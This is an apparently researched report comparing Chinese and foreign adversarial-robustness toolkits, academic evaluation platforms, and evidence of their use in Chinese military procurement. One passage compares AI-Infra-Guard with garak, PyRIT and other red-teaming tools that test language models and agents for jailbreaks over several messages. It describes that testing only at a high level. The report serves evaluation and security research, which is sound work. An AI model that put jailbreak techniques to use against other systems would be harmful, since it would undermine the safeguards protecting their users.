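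In the translation, users who follow the documentation and enter 2 for an L2 attack get an error, because the translated code accepts only "L2". The attack takes ten steps by default, compared with 100 in AutoAttack.

EasyRobust builds on PyTorch and on PyTorch Image Models, a widely used collection of networks, and runs AutoAttack on RobustBench's selection of 5,000 images. Most of its 27 methods come from other groups. For 11 methods that Alibaba retrained, the EasyRobust paper reports the mean corruption error of both Alibaba's version and the original. Alibaba's version has a lower error in eight cases and a higher error in three. One of the eight, the Robust Vision Transformer, is Alibaba's own design. The results for the other seven are useful independent evidence that the methods work, which a library that only copied the original models could not provide.

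Yang and colleagues say that AI-Infra-Guard's jailbreak tests build on DeepTeam, an open-source framework from the company Confident AI. They describe their own contribution to the tests as combining many existing attacks and data sets, not creating a new attack.

### What the Chinese developers added

X-Lab's attacks on cloud services were AdvBox's clearest addition. Goodman and colleagues say that these, together with the T-shirt and the attacks on faces, set their toolkit apart from CleverHans, Foolbox and ART. ART now has a class for black-box models that a tester can use to attack a remote service, so part of this advantage has disappeared. AdvBox's command-line attack depends on a foreign component, Oracle's GraphPipe.

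Huawei added support for MindSpore and its Ascend processors, and put attacks, fuzz testing and privacy tests in one library. The underlying ideas came from published research, but no foreign library in this comparison could run a white-box attack on a MindSpore model. Huawei also wrote the robustness requirements for its Common Criteria evaluations.

Alibaba added its own team's research results, the Robust Vision Transformer and discrete adversarial training. Its adversarially trained models save other researchers a large amount of computation.

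Foreign libraries also adopted ideas from China. In 2017, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua, published an attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, which helps its adversarial examples fool other models. Ding and colleagues included it in AdverTorch in Canada, and AdvBox and MindArmour also have it. Finding the same attack in a Chinese and a foreign toolkit doesn't by itself show which country the idea came from.

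### Upkeep in 2025 and 2026

None of the three Chinese image toolkits had a release in 2025 or 2026. MindArmour may have changed a little after its last release in June 2023, since Auto-PGD appears in the source code but in none of the release notes.

ART is in better condition, but its development has also slowed. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists two additions: support for recent YOLO object detectors and a robustness score that uses generative models. The same version removed support for MXNet and TensorFlow 1, which AdvBox still requires. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* dates version 1.20.1 to July 7, 2025, and that version was still the latest in June 2026.

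That 11-month gap is unusual for ART. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 67 releases, about one every five weeks. People still use the library. pepy.tech recorded 27,716 downloads in 30 days, although that figure includes automated downloads by test systems and so overstates the number of users.

ART also has a security flaw that affects all versions up to 1.20.1 and has a severity of 9.8 out of 10, according to releasealert.dev. The flaw is in a component for Kubeflow, a platform that runs machine-learning jobs. When this component loads a model for a robustness test, it can run code that an attacker has hidden in the model file. A laboratory that tests outside suppliers' models this way could infect its own computers.

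Foolbox's developers rewrote version 3 from scratch for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, according to the project page. AdvBox still builds on version 1, so it doesn't benefit from the new code.

Ownership may help explain why ART lasted longer. IBM moved it to LF AI, a foundation for open-source AI projects, in July 2020, according to LF AI. Other organizations can take over work there if one sponsor loses interest. A single account made most of the code changes to Baidu's AdvBox, so the project could stop when one developer moved on. ART's long pause shows, though, that moving to a foundation doesn't guarantee continuous development.

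### AI-Infra-Guard, garak and PyRIT

The foreign counterparts of AI-Infra-Guard are tools for testing language models. The best known are garak, which the American chipmaker Nvidia maintains, and Microsoft's PyRIT. The developers of both published papers in 2024, a year before Tencent released AI-Infra-Guard. Yang and colleagues compared what these tools covered in June 2026:

| Tool | Server software | Tools that agents load | Agents | Language models | Jailbreaks over several messages |
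|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| PyRIT | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| promptfoo | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepTeam | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI-Infra-Guard is the broadest of the five tools, but Tencent's researchers chose the comparison's columns and filled them in. Their full comparison has four more columns for special abilities, and AI-Infra-Guard is the only tool with a "yes" in every column. The developers of garak or PyRIT might have included features that AI-Infra-Guard lacks.

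A "yes" also doesn't measure how well a tool works. Yang and colleagues didn't compare how many jailbreaks AI-Infra-Guard, garak and PyRIT each found in the same models. A fair test would give every tool the same harmful requests, number of messages and judge. Because AI-Infra-Guard's jailbreak module builds on DeepTeam, those two might well find many of the same weaknesses.

AI-Infra-Guard has no proven advantage over the foreign tools for someone who only wants to test a language model's safeguards. There is more reason to use it in an organization that runs its own servers and agents, because the foreign jailbreak testers don't scan server software and the specialized scanners in Tencent's comparison each cover only part of the system. None of the nine foreign tools audits agent skills.

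Baidu and Huawei entered an established field, as several libraries for adversarial attacks on images already existed when Baidu's AdvBox appeared. Tencent developed a scanner for the protocol through which many agents load tools, which dates only from November 2024, so all developers of such scanners started at about the same time.

### Foreign research or domestic frameworks?

One explanation for this history is that Chinese companies depended on foreign research, which they repackaged. AdvBox took code from Foolbox, and its defenses closely match ART's. The borrowed code is better evidence of dependence than the borrowed attacks. All five attacks in the timeline come from papers written abroad, but a toolkit is supposed to collect other people's methods, and foreign libraries repackaged much of the same research. IBM, which developed ART, didn't invent FGSM or the Carlini-Wagner attack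 either.

The other explanation is that the companies needed tools for frameworks that foreign developers ignored. ART, Foolbox and AdverTorch list no support for PaddlePaddle or MindSpore. This explains MindArmour well, since Huawei launched it in the same month as MindSpore.

Huawei could have added MindSpore support to ART instead of building a whole library. Nicolae and colleagues designed ART so that a developer could add a framework by writing one class, with functions that return predictions and gradients and train the model. The attacks would then work without changes. MindArmour's own PGD attack works like ART's attacks. It gets the gradient from MindSpore, converts it to an ordinary array and alters the image outside the framework.

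The fuzzer and the differentially private training would have been harder to add to ART because they depend more closely on MindSpore. Huawei may also have wanted a library it controlled and could submit for certification under its own name, but it hasn't given this as a reason.

The need to support a company's own framework only partly explains AdvBox. PaddlePaddle support was a good reason to adapt Foolbox instead of using it unchanged, but early versions of AdvBox also supported TensorFlow, Keras and Caffe2, and the developers soon added PyTorch, so they evidently wanted users of other frameworks too. That need doesn't explain EasyRobust, which runs only on PyTorch, or AI-Infra-Guard, which doesn't depend on any framework.

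Neither explanation accounts for what happened after the launches. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack's code for anyone to use, and Huawei eventually adapted one part. PaddlePaddle and MindSpore users still needed a strong standard test. Baidu and Huawei most likely didn't add one because they had stopped investing in the toolkits.

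## What researchers at defense-linked universities recommended and used

In October 2022, four researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, published a survey of how to test image classifiers against attack, *A Review of Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Image Classification* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2022). They compare ten tools, including Baidu's AdvBox but not Huawei's MindArmour. They single out Foolbox, CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), all foreign, as the most used.

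### Who wrote the review

NUDT belongs to the People's Liberation Army. The authors' work is close to model qualification. Three of the four list test and evaluation among their research fields, and one of them, Professor Yang Kewei, also lists defense acquisition. The Chinese term Li and Yang use for their field literally means "testing and appraisal", which covers formal judgment as well as measurement.

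The review deals with civilian uses such as finance, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The National Natural Science Foundation of China and Hunan province funded it. It opens with three attacks on real systems, including Tencent Keen Lab's lane attack on a Tesla. The authors' fields may explain their interest in the subject, but those fields don't show that a military office asked for the review or acted on it.

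### The ten tools

Li and colleagues counted each tool's contents in March 2022:

| Tool | Developer | Year given | Attacks | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Pennsylvania State University | 2016 | 16 | 1 |
| Foolbox | University of Tübingen | 2017 | 48 | None listed |
| ART | IBM Research Ireland | 2018 | 38 | More than 30 |
| DEEPSEC | Zhejiang University | 2019 | 16 | 13 |
| AdverTorch | Borealis AI | 2019 | 21 | 7 |
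| ARES | Tsinghua University | 2020 | 19 | 10 |
| AdvBox | Baidu | 2020 | 10 | 6 |
| DeepRobust | Michigan State University | 2020 | 10 for images, 9 for graphs | 8 for images, 6 for graphs |
| AISafety | Beihang University | 2021 | 20 | 5 |
| RobustBench | University of Tübingen | 2021 | None listed | More than 120 ready-made models |

AdvBox has the fewest attacks of the nine tools that contain any. The review dates it to 2020, the year of its paper, although Baidu had released the code in 2018. The ten attacks it lists match those in Baidu's manual, which omits PGD, and the six defenses match those in the AdvBox paper, which includes PGD among the attacks. Li and colleagues therefore probably compiled the entry from documentation and didn't run the software. They also repeat Baidu's claim that AdvBox can benchmark robustness without testing it.

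The table omits MindArmour, although it had been public for two years by then. The literature survey may have missed it because Huawei described it mainly in manuals and release notes, whereas every tool in the table has an academic paper. The table also has columns for 15 frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle but not MindSpore, on which MindArmour depends. EasyRobust was only a few weeks old in March 2022, and AI-Infra-Guard did not yet exist.

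An appendix names the attacks in each tool except RobustBench. It lists AutoAttack, by then the standard minimum test for a defense, only for ART and ARES, and the main text doesn't discuss it. A reader who chose a tool by the number of attacks would pick Foolbox, whose list doesn't include AutoAttack.

### Citations as a measure of use

Li and colleagues measured each tool's popularity by how often its paper was cited on Google Scholar. A footnote explains that they counted each citation as one use of the tool in an evaluation. They name Foolbox, CleverHans and ART as the most popular, and suggest that readers consider this ranking along with their own needs.

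Counting citations can overstate how much a tool is used. The review cites the papers for all ten tools but runs none of them, so it added as many as ten "uses" to the next count. Citation counts can also miss real use, because researchers often run a library without citing its paper, and engineers in a company or a weapons laboratory may publish nothing.

Age also distorts the ranking. CleverHans had five more years than AISafety to collect citations, and anyone who used AdvBox before January 2020 had no AdvBox paper to cite. Researchers also cite some of the papers for their results, so one who mentions RobustBench may be quoting its leaderboard without running its code.

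Finally, the count includes citations from around the world, so even if every citation stood for an experiment, the total wouldn't show which tools Chinese researchers preferred, let alone what researchers at military universities preferred. The ranking is good evidence that Foolbox, CleverHans and ART were well known in 2022, and that researchers at a military university were willing to point colleagues to foreign software.

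### Three rules for a valid test

Li and colleagues give three rules for evaluating a model, based on a 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and others:

1. Choose attacks that suit the model, and don't rely on their default settings. Try combinations of settings to produce attacks of different strengths.
2. Report accuracy on unaltered images, and make sure that the model still performs well on them.
3. Match the analysis to the need. In theory the worst result under attack is the one that counts, but in practice testers often use an average, and then they should also report the variance.

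Applying the first rule would expose several weak tests of the Chinese toolkits. Huawei's certified tests of MindArmour, for example, used five PGD steps, and its Carlini-Wagner attack left an undefended network with 64% accuracy. AutoAttack avoids such weak tests by using fixed settings, whereas following the NUDT rule takes skill and a lot of computation.

In their second rule, Li and colleagues call it unacceptable to gain robustness by sacrificing accuracy on ordinary images. Taken literally, this would exclude almost every defended model, because adversarial training nearly always reduces that accuracy. A workable version would set separate minimums for accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on adversarial ones.

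The third rule is too permissive when an enemy is involved. Suppose a model keeps 80% accuracy under one attack and 20% under another. The average is 50%, but an attacker who can run both will choose the second. An average makes sense for weather or sensor noise, because neither is chosen to exploit the model's weak point.

### Thirty-five metrics and no common framework

Most of the review is a catalogue of 35 metrics, each with one to four stars for how closely it relates to adversarial robustness. Fourteen get four stars, including perturbation size and several curves that plot accuracy against it. Plain accuracy under attack gets three, because a single figure gives only a partial view.

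Li and colleagues give the three neuron-coverage metrics one star. They cite the study of 100 networks that found little relation between coverage and robustness, and they advise using coverage only to judge how thorough a test was. All three are among the five metrics in MindArmour's fuzz tester, which the review doesn't discuss.

Li and colleagues conclude that there was not yet a fair and unified metric or method, and that research on evaluation was still at an early stage. They argue that toolkits had not solved the problem, because collecting many attacks in one library doesn't guarantee that two laboratories test under the same conditions. They call for a standard framework with fixed attacks, data sets and metrics.

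Their own catalogue shows how far off this was. They took many of its entries from the Beihang group behind AISafety, whose paper, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, defines some of them differently:

- "AAB", or adversarial accuracy on black-box attacks, is the share of attacked images that the model gets right in the Beihang paper and the share that it gets wrong in the review. A model that resists 70 of 100 attacks scores 70% by one definition and 30% by the other.
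- "ACTC", the average confidence in the true class, covers only successful attacks in the Beihang paper and only failed ones in the review.

The Beihang group revised its paper after the review cited it, so a change between versions may explain the mismatch. In a third case, Guo and colleagues calculate the mean corruption error as a plain average, while Alibaba's EasyRobust scores it relative to AlexNet. If a model mislabels 40% of images under every kind of corruption and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the model scores 40 on Beihang's platform and 50 on Alibaba's.

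Li and colleagues also want more research on attackers who lack full knowledge of the model. They write that in the physical world, such attackers may combine adversarial changes with natural noise, or exploit a system's reliance on information about time and place. These conditions are closer to a military setting than limited pixel changes to CIFAR-10 images are, but the review names no tool for testing models under them.

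### Which universities have defense links

The review lists AISafety, ARES and DEEPSEC, three platforms from Chinese universities, alongside AdvBox. The main public evidence on these universities' defense links comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that relied largely on the web pages of Chinese universities and government agencies.

The evidence is strongest for Beihang, which developed AISafety. Joske's *China Defence Universities Tracker* (2019) lists Beihang among the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities under the ministry that oversees China's defense industry. Beihang spent roughly 60% of its research budget on defense. According to ASPI's accompanying database of the same name, 29% of Beihang's 2018 graduates who found jobs went into the defense sector.

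ASPI also includes Beihang's State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment in its list of major defense laboratories. Six of the AISafety paper's ten authors work there. Unlike most laboratories on the list, its Chinese name doesn't mention defense, so the listing alone doesn't prove that its robustness work was military.

Zhejiang University, which developed DEEPSEC, is a civilian university with defense ties. China's defense industry agency has helped develop the university since 2016 under a joint-construction agreement. According to ASPI, the university has at least three defense laboratories and a security credential that allows it to work on classified military projects.

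The evidence of defense links is weaker for Tsinghua, the home of ARES. Joske lists it among 61 universities with joint-construction agreements, which are meant to expand defense research but don't show how much of it a university does. thu-ml's *ARES* project page acknowledges funding from a national research program, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a Tsinghua institute, but not from any military body.

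These ties may have grown since 2019. *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, an article in The Strategist on the database's later expansion, reports that dozens of top Chinese universities have deepened their research partnerships with state-owned defense manufacturers.

### Beihang's AISafety

AISafety is an open-source platform built on PyTorch. Guo and colleagues list 15 adversarial attacks, 19 kinds of image corruption and ten defenses in it, while the NUDT review lists 20 attacks and five defenses. It can test models written in several programming languages by running them in separate software containers. Two of the paper's authors work at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and others work at a Beihang institute for unmanned systems and a national laboratory for simulating complex systems.

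The developers mainly argue that accuracy under attack gives too little information about why a defense works or fails. They therefore offer 23 metrics, by their count. Some describe the test images, such as how visible the changes are and how many neurons the images activate. Others describe the model, including its confidence in wrong answers and how strongly its neurons react to an attack.

Guo and colleagues compared defended and undefended networks on several data sets. Their ImageNet results for ResNet-50 show how misleading a transferred attack can be. In the table, the direct attack is PGD using the tested model's own gradients, and the transferred attack uses images made with another network, Inception-V3. Both attacks limit how much any pixel can change.

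| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Under direct PGD | Under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 74.2% | 5.5% | 26.6% |
| TRADES, which trades some clean accuracy for robustness | 40.6% | 4.4% | 37.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, which trains for similar outputs on clean and attacked images | 56.2% | 0.4% | 55.7% |
| Feature denoising, which filters the network's internal signals | 62.0% | 6.8% | 63.1% |

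The undefended network is the most robust of the five in the transferred test but has no robustness in the direct test. Guo and colleagues rightly conclude that transferred attacks can be a poor indicator of robustness, especially on large data sets.

The defended networks are also surprisingly weak. PGD adversarial training leaves 0.2% accuracy under an attack labeled "AA", presumably AutoAttack, while Alibaba's adversarially trained ResNet50 keeps about 35%. The body of the Beihang paper doesn't state the perturbation budgets, so the gap may come from larger perturbations, poor training or both.

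In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, beats TRADES under every white-box attack. It keeps 55.5% accuracy under L-infinity PGD, compared with 36.7% for TRADES. Yet they write that TRADES is the most robust defense against almost all attacks on small data sets. That conclusion may date from an earlier version of the paper that didn't include AWP.

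More metrics don't always make a better test. One of the structural metrics, empirical boundary distance, is measured by moving each image in many random directions, recording the shortest move that changes the label, and averaging this over the images. A larger distance is supposed to mean a stronger model, but on ImageNet the undefended network scores 35.2 and the network with PGD adversarial training scores only 18.1.

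A model's boundaries can be distant in most directions but very close in the direction the gradient reveals, and an attacker doesn't move at random. Guo and colleagues recommend this metric for random noise, but Li and colleagues suggest it as one of four example metrics for evaluating adversarial robustness.

### Tsinghua's ARES

Tsinghua researchers built ARES with the company RealAI after finding AdvBox and other libraries inadequate for their tests. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019), the first version of the paper behind ARES, proposes replacing a single score with two curves.

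One curve plots a model's accuracy against the perturbation budget. Suppose model A keeps 60% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, while model B keeps 50% and 35%. Model A would rank higher in a test at 4/255 alone, and model B would rank higher in a test at 8/255 alone. The curve shows both results and the budget at which the ranking changes.

The other curve plots accuracy against the attacker's effort, measured in queries to the model or steps of the attack. In an example that the NUDT review reproduces, an ordinary network and one with a defense called DeepDefense both fall to zero accuracy by 20,000 queries, so a table of final scores would show them as equal. But the ordinary network's accuracy falls more slowly, which means the defense reduced the number of queries this attack needed.

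ARES can test TensorFlow and PyTorch models and comes with eight ready-made models for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Its project page describes a benchmark with 15 attacks and 16 defenses, but Li and colleagues count 19 attacks and 10 defenses. Later additions could explain the extra attacks but not the smaller number of defenses, so the two counts probably rest on different definitions of a defense. RealAI and its partners later built a public benchmark on ARES.

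The curves are more useful for qualification than AdvBox's yes-or-no result on a single image, because a testing office could set its threshold at the budget it expects an attacker to have.

### Zhejiang's DEEPSEC

DEEPSEC is the oldest of the three university platforms and has the most serious known faults. *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, a page from NESA, the Zhejiang laboratory that developed it, describes 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defenses. The accompanying paper, *DEEPSEC* (2019), appeared at a leading security conference. It concludes, among other things, that combining several defenses doesn't improve protection overall but does raise the minimum level of protection.

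In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) rejects DEEPSEC's results. DEEPSEC's developers generated adversarial images on an undefended model and then tested each defended model on those same images. This measured only resistance to transferred attacks, although the developers described it as a white-box test. They also ranked the defenses by their average result over many attacks, even though an attacker would use the most effective one.

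Carlini also found programming errors. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST digits, fooled the model 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version fooled the same model 66% of the time. JSMA's success rate was 76% in DEEPSEC and 95% with the official code in CleverHans.

DEEPSEC's developers also implemented adversarial training incorrectly. They trained a small network for 20 passes through the data and mixed in clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method calls for a large network and 83 passes. These differences may explain why training with a weaker attack seemed to work better than training with PGD.

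DEEPSEC's developers should have noticed a problem when an attack with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. At 0.5, an attacker can already turn any image solid gray. Carlini examined four of DEEPSEC's attacks and one defense, found a significant flaw in each, and advised against using DEEPSEC to evaluate defenses until its developers had confirmed that the rest were correct.

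That probably never happened in the public code. Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* dates the last change to May 21, 2019, the same month as the critique. Three years later, the NUDT review calls the platform comprehensive and systematic and doesn't mention the critique. Inclusion in the review's table therefore doesn't show that a tool was checked for the review, whether the tool is DEEPSEC or AdvBox.

DEEPSEC may have influenced Beihang's platform. In the NUDT appendix, AISafety's list includes 15 of DEEPSEC's 16 attacks and shares unusual abbreviations, such as "BLB" for an attack that most libraries call L-BFGS. Guo and colleagues also credit several metrics to the DEEPSEC paper. It is unclear whether they reused any of its code. If they did, they must have fixed or replaced at least PGD, because their version reduces their undefended networks to zero accuracy.

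### What the researchers ran

All three university groups wrote their own platforms instead of adopting a company's. Guo and colleagues ran their experiments on AISafety. They mention Foolbox and CleverHans only to argue that AISafety does more, and they don't mention AdvBox or MindArmour. Tsinghua's researchers knew about AdvBox but built ARES. The DEEPSEC team reimplemented existing attacks, although Carlini points out that correct open-source versions were already available.

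Academic incentives probably explain part of this, since researchers can publish a paper on a new platform but not on an experiment run on Baidu's software. The groups also wanted features that AdvBox lacked, such as the robustness curves and the structural metrics. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of what a military testing office would do, because such an office doesn't need to publish and might prefer software that someone else maintains.

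Of these works, only the NUDT review has authors at a military university, and it reports no experiments. It shows that they knew AdvBox and considered it worth listing, but not that they installed it.

Four groups are also too few to establish what defense-linked researchers normally use. Their papers first appeared between 2019 and 2022, too early to reflect any adoption of EasyRobust or AI-Infra-Guard. A better study would sample experimental papers from 2022 to 2026 by authors at military universities, defense manufacturers and universities like Beihang, and record which toolkit each paper names.

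Such a sample would have to include papers that name no toolkit, and there could be many. FGSM takes only a few lines of code in PyTorch, and PGD takes only a few more, so a researcher may write the attack from scratch or copy it from a library without mentioning the source. If a paper doesn't name AdvBox or MindArmour, that is only weak evidence that the researchers didn't use them.

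## Military procurement and the evidence of official use

Papers can show what researchers tried, but a military office must decide whether a model qualifies for military service. The best evidence that such an office had adopted one of the four toolkits would be a tender, contract, test procedure or test report that names the toolkit and sets a pass threshold. Studies of Chinese military tenders from 2025 and 2026 describe demand for language models, American processors and Huawei chips, but they were not designed to find out which software the military uses to test its models.

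### What would count as adoption

Suppose a naval office issues a tender for a model that finds ships in harbor camera footage. The tender requires at least 70% accuracy on 5,000 of the navy's own images under MindArmour's PGD attack, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 50 steps. This hypothetical tender would show that the office had chosen MindArmour to qualify models, and a signed test report would show that the office had run the test.

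The tender is much stronger evidence because it both names MindArmour and sets the 70% threshold. If it gave only the threshold, the office could use IBM's library or the supplier's own code, and if it gave only the name, the office might want MindArmour for research or teaching.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Test report with the toolkit, the model, its score and the pass mark | An office used the toolkit to qualify a model |
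| Tender, contract or test procedure with the toolkit and a pass mark | An office chose the toolkit for qualification |
| Tender or contract that names the toolkit but no pass mark | An office wanted the toolkit for some purpose |
| Experiment in a paper from a military laboratory | Researchers ran the toolkit |
| Copy of the code on a laboratory's server | Someone stored the toolkit |
| Version for an operating system that the military uses | The toolkit could run there |

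The military university's review of ten tools is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because it lists AdvBox without any report that the reviewers ran it. Huawei's Common Criteria certificates are based on named attacks and thresholds, but a civilian body issued them, and they cover the software rather than a military model.

### What the military asked for

The largest public studies of these purchases come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted systems to detect American naval forces on and under the sea, recognize people by face or gait, create and detect deepfakes, and help commanders choose targets.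 An enemy would want to fool many of these systems, so the PLA has good reason to test their adversarial robustness.

Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Formal qualification matters most for equipment about to enter service, so this collection probably lacks many of the documents where it would most likely appear. The researchers also didn't count requests by AI technique, so the study has no figure for robustness tests.

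Unlike the PLA's requests, award notices show who won the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. They name 1,560 winning organizations, led by state-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing military ties. CSET researched only the 338 that won at least two contracts, so the other 1,222 could include a small company that won a single contract to test a model.

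More recent tenders often name the AI model the buyer wants. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, reports that dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months asked for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters reported in BusinessWorld that it saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 but only one that named Alibaba's language model, Qwen. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters' questions about military use of Qwen. Such use wouldn't imply use of EasyRobust, because EasyRobust tests image models and isn't part of Qwen.

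The most detailed examples come from McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an article from April 2026:

| Date | Buyer | Request | Products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | PLA unit | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer | Nvidia V100 or A100 processors |
| March 2025 | Military unit in Anhui province | Practice network for cyberattack and defense | DeepSeek |
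| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | 16 processors for modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | Nvidia H100, DeepSeek, Qwen |
| July 2025 | Not given | Server to simulate a "demonstration and verification system" | Nvidia H20 |
| August 2025 | PLA unit | System for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |

These are requests, and McFaul and Bresnick don't say which companies won the contracts or whether the buyers received what they asked for.

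Two of the five examples sound like testing. The Anhui unit wanted "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", but the language model would help to attack computer networks rather than be tested for weaknesses. The July 2025 request mentions verification, which McFaul and Bresnick think could involve modeling weapons systems. Their article does not mention adversarial examples or any of the four toolkits, but it is about China's access to American chips, so its examples are a poor guide to how the PLA tests its models.

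The tenders show that military buyers name products when they care which one they get, so it is plausible that some tender would name a toolkit. But a buyer has to pay for a processor and needs the supplier to install the right language model, whereas anyone can download AdvBox or MindArmour for free. An office could therefore use either toolkit without mentioning it in a tender.

### How to search the tenders for robustness tests

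Searching the original notices for the toolkits' names would be a direct way to settle the question, but outsiders can't easily do this. The requests behind the 2026 CSET study are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. They invite readers to contact them about sources, so a researcher could ask them to search their saved copies for the names.

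Searching for the toolkits' names alone would not be enough, since a tender might ask for adversarial testing without naming the software. The Chinese word for "adversarial", 对抗, is also an ordinary military term for confrontation and countermeasures, as in 电子对抗 (electronic warfare), so a search for 对抗 and "test" would find jamming trials and war games. The phrase for "adversarial example", 对抗样本, is much more specific. A useful search would combine it with the Chinese terms for robustness and for the individual attacks, and someone would then have to read each match to see whether it sets a threshold.

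Even a thorough search could find little if the PLA has few formal procedures for testing AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reports that Chinese experts worried about the PLA's weak standards and its testing and evaluation practices. An office without a settled procedure might test models informally or rely on the supplier's results.

### From Ascend chips to MindArmour

Military use of Huawei's chips is the strongest indirect evidence of official use for any of the four toolkits. Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents and found that PLA-affiliated organizations had sought and used Huawei chips. Huawei declined to comment on military use of its chips.

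Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, analyzed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and found that the PLA had made more use of contractors that claim to rely only on domestic hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips (Taipei Times, 2025, carrying the same Reuters report). Reuters couldn't confirm this. Contractors also have a commercial reason to claim they use only Chinese hardware, so the claim is weaker evidence than an inventory of the machines they installed.

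McFaul and Bresnick also found many PLA documents that require domestic technology. If the requirement extended to testing software, it would favor MindArmour over IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. But they found hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, so the PLA had not switched completely to Chinese chips.

Getting from a Huawei chip to a qualified model takes five steps:

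1. A military unit runs its AI models on Ascend processors.
2. It builds or converts the models in MindSpore.
3. It installs MindArmour.
4. It uses MindArmour to attack a model meant for service.
5. An office compares the result with a pass mark and accepts or rejects the model.

The Reuters findings support the first step, at least for PLA-affiliated organizations. The second step doesn't follow from the first, because Huawei also provides software that runs PyTorch models on Ascend. A unit that wants to use DeepSeek or Qwen on Huawei hardware may therefore not need MindSpore.

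The third step requires a deliberate choice. According to MindSpore's installation guide for MindArmour, users first install the framework and then add a matching version of MindArmour as a separate package. A supplier could therefore deliver an Ascend server with a working copy of MindSpore and no MindArmour. The guide includes a command to check for the library, which returns the error "No module named 'mindarmour'" if it is not installed.

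The fourth step depends on the kind of model the unit has. MindArmour attacks image models, so it would be a reasonable choice for a network that finds ships in ordinary photographs, but it is the wrong tool for the DeepSeek systems in many of the recent tenders. It would also be little help to the laboratory that wanted to model infrared characteristics, since its documentation lists no support for infrared data.

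An Ascend contract whose software list included MindArmour would link the first step to the third. Evidence for the last two steps would have to come from test records. Without such documents, the purchase of a Huawei chip shows only that MindArmour could be useful to the buyer.

### Copies of the code and compatible systems

Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, has at least two copies of MindArmour on its code servers. The older copy appears to date from MindArmour's first version, and the version table in the newer copy goes up to 2.0.0, the last release.

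The copies are genuine, but a research institute could keep them for many reasons. It may mirror open-source projects so that its staff can download them quickly or still have them if the original site closes. It may also want to study or teach the code. Users who follow the project's guide in the older copy would download the code from Gitee, the public Chinese site, like any other user. Neither copy comes with a test report, a military model or a pass mark, and nothing in them shows that anyone ran the software.

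A copy of a toolkit would be more informative if someone had changed it for a particular purpose. For example, a settings file with a fixed attack budget and threshold, or a program that loaded images from a military sensor, would suggest real use. The date and author of the change could then help identify the project behind it.

The version of MindSpore for the Kylin operating system is even weaker evidence. Kylin is a Chinese system based on Linux that began at the National University of Defense Technology, the military university whose researchers reviewed the ten tools. But civilian government offices and companies also use Kylin, so Huawei had ordinary commercial reasons to support it. The build shows that MindSpore can run on Kylin, but a user would still have to install MindArmour separately.

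### The US list of Chinese military companies

All four companies are on the US Department of Defense's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after the section of the law that requires it. The current version, from June 2026, added Alibaba and Baidu. Tencent joined in January 2025, and Huawei was already on the list before the latest update. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a short reason for each:

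| Company | Reason for the listing | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Affiliated indirectly with the commission that manages state-owned companies, and with the industry ministry | Denies that it is a military company; sued in June 2026 |
| Baidu | The same as for Alibaba | Denies that it is a military company |
| Huawei | Affiliated indirectly with the same commission and directly with the industry ministry | Declined to comment in 2025 on military use of its chips |
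| Tencent | Affiliated indirectly with the PLA | Denies that it is a military company; seeks removal |

The day after the June notice, Baidu (2026) said there was "no justification" for its inclusion. Alibaba called its listing "arbitrary and capricious", according to CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation*, and filed its lawsuit in a federal court in San Jose, California. Tencent told the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2025 that its listing was a mistake, as ABC News' *Chinese tech companies Tencent, CATL and others protest US listings* reports. Huawei's comment in the table addresses a narrower question about its chips and neither confirms nor denies the grounds for its listing.

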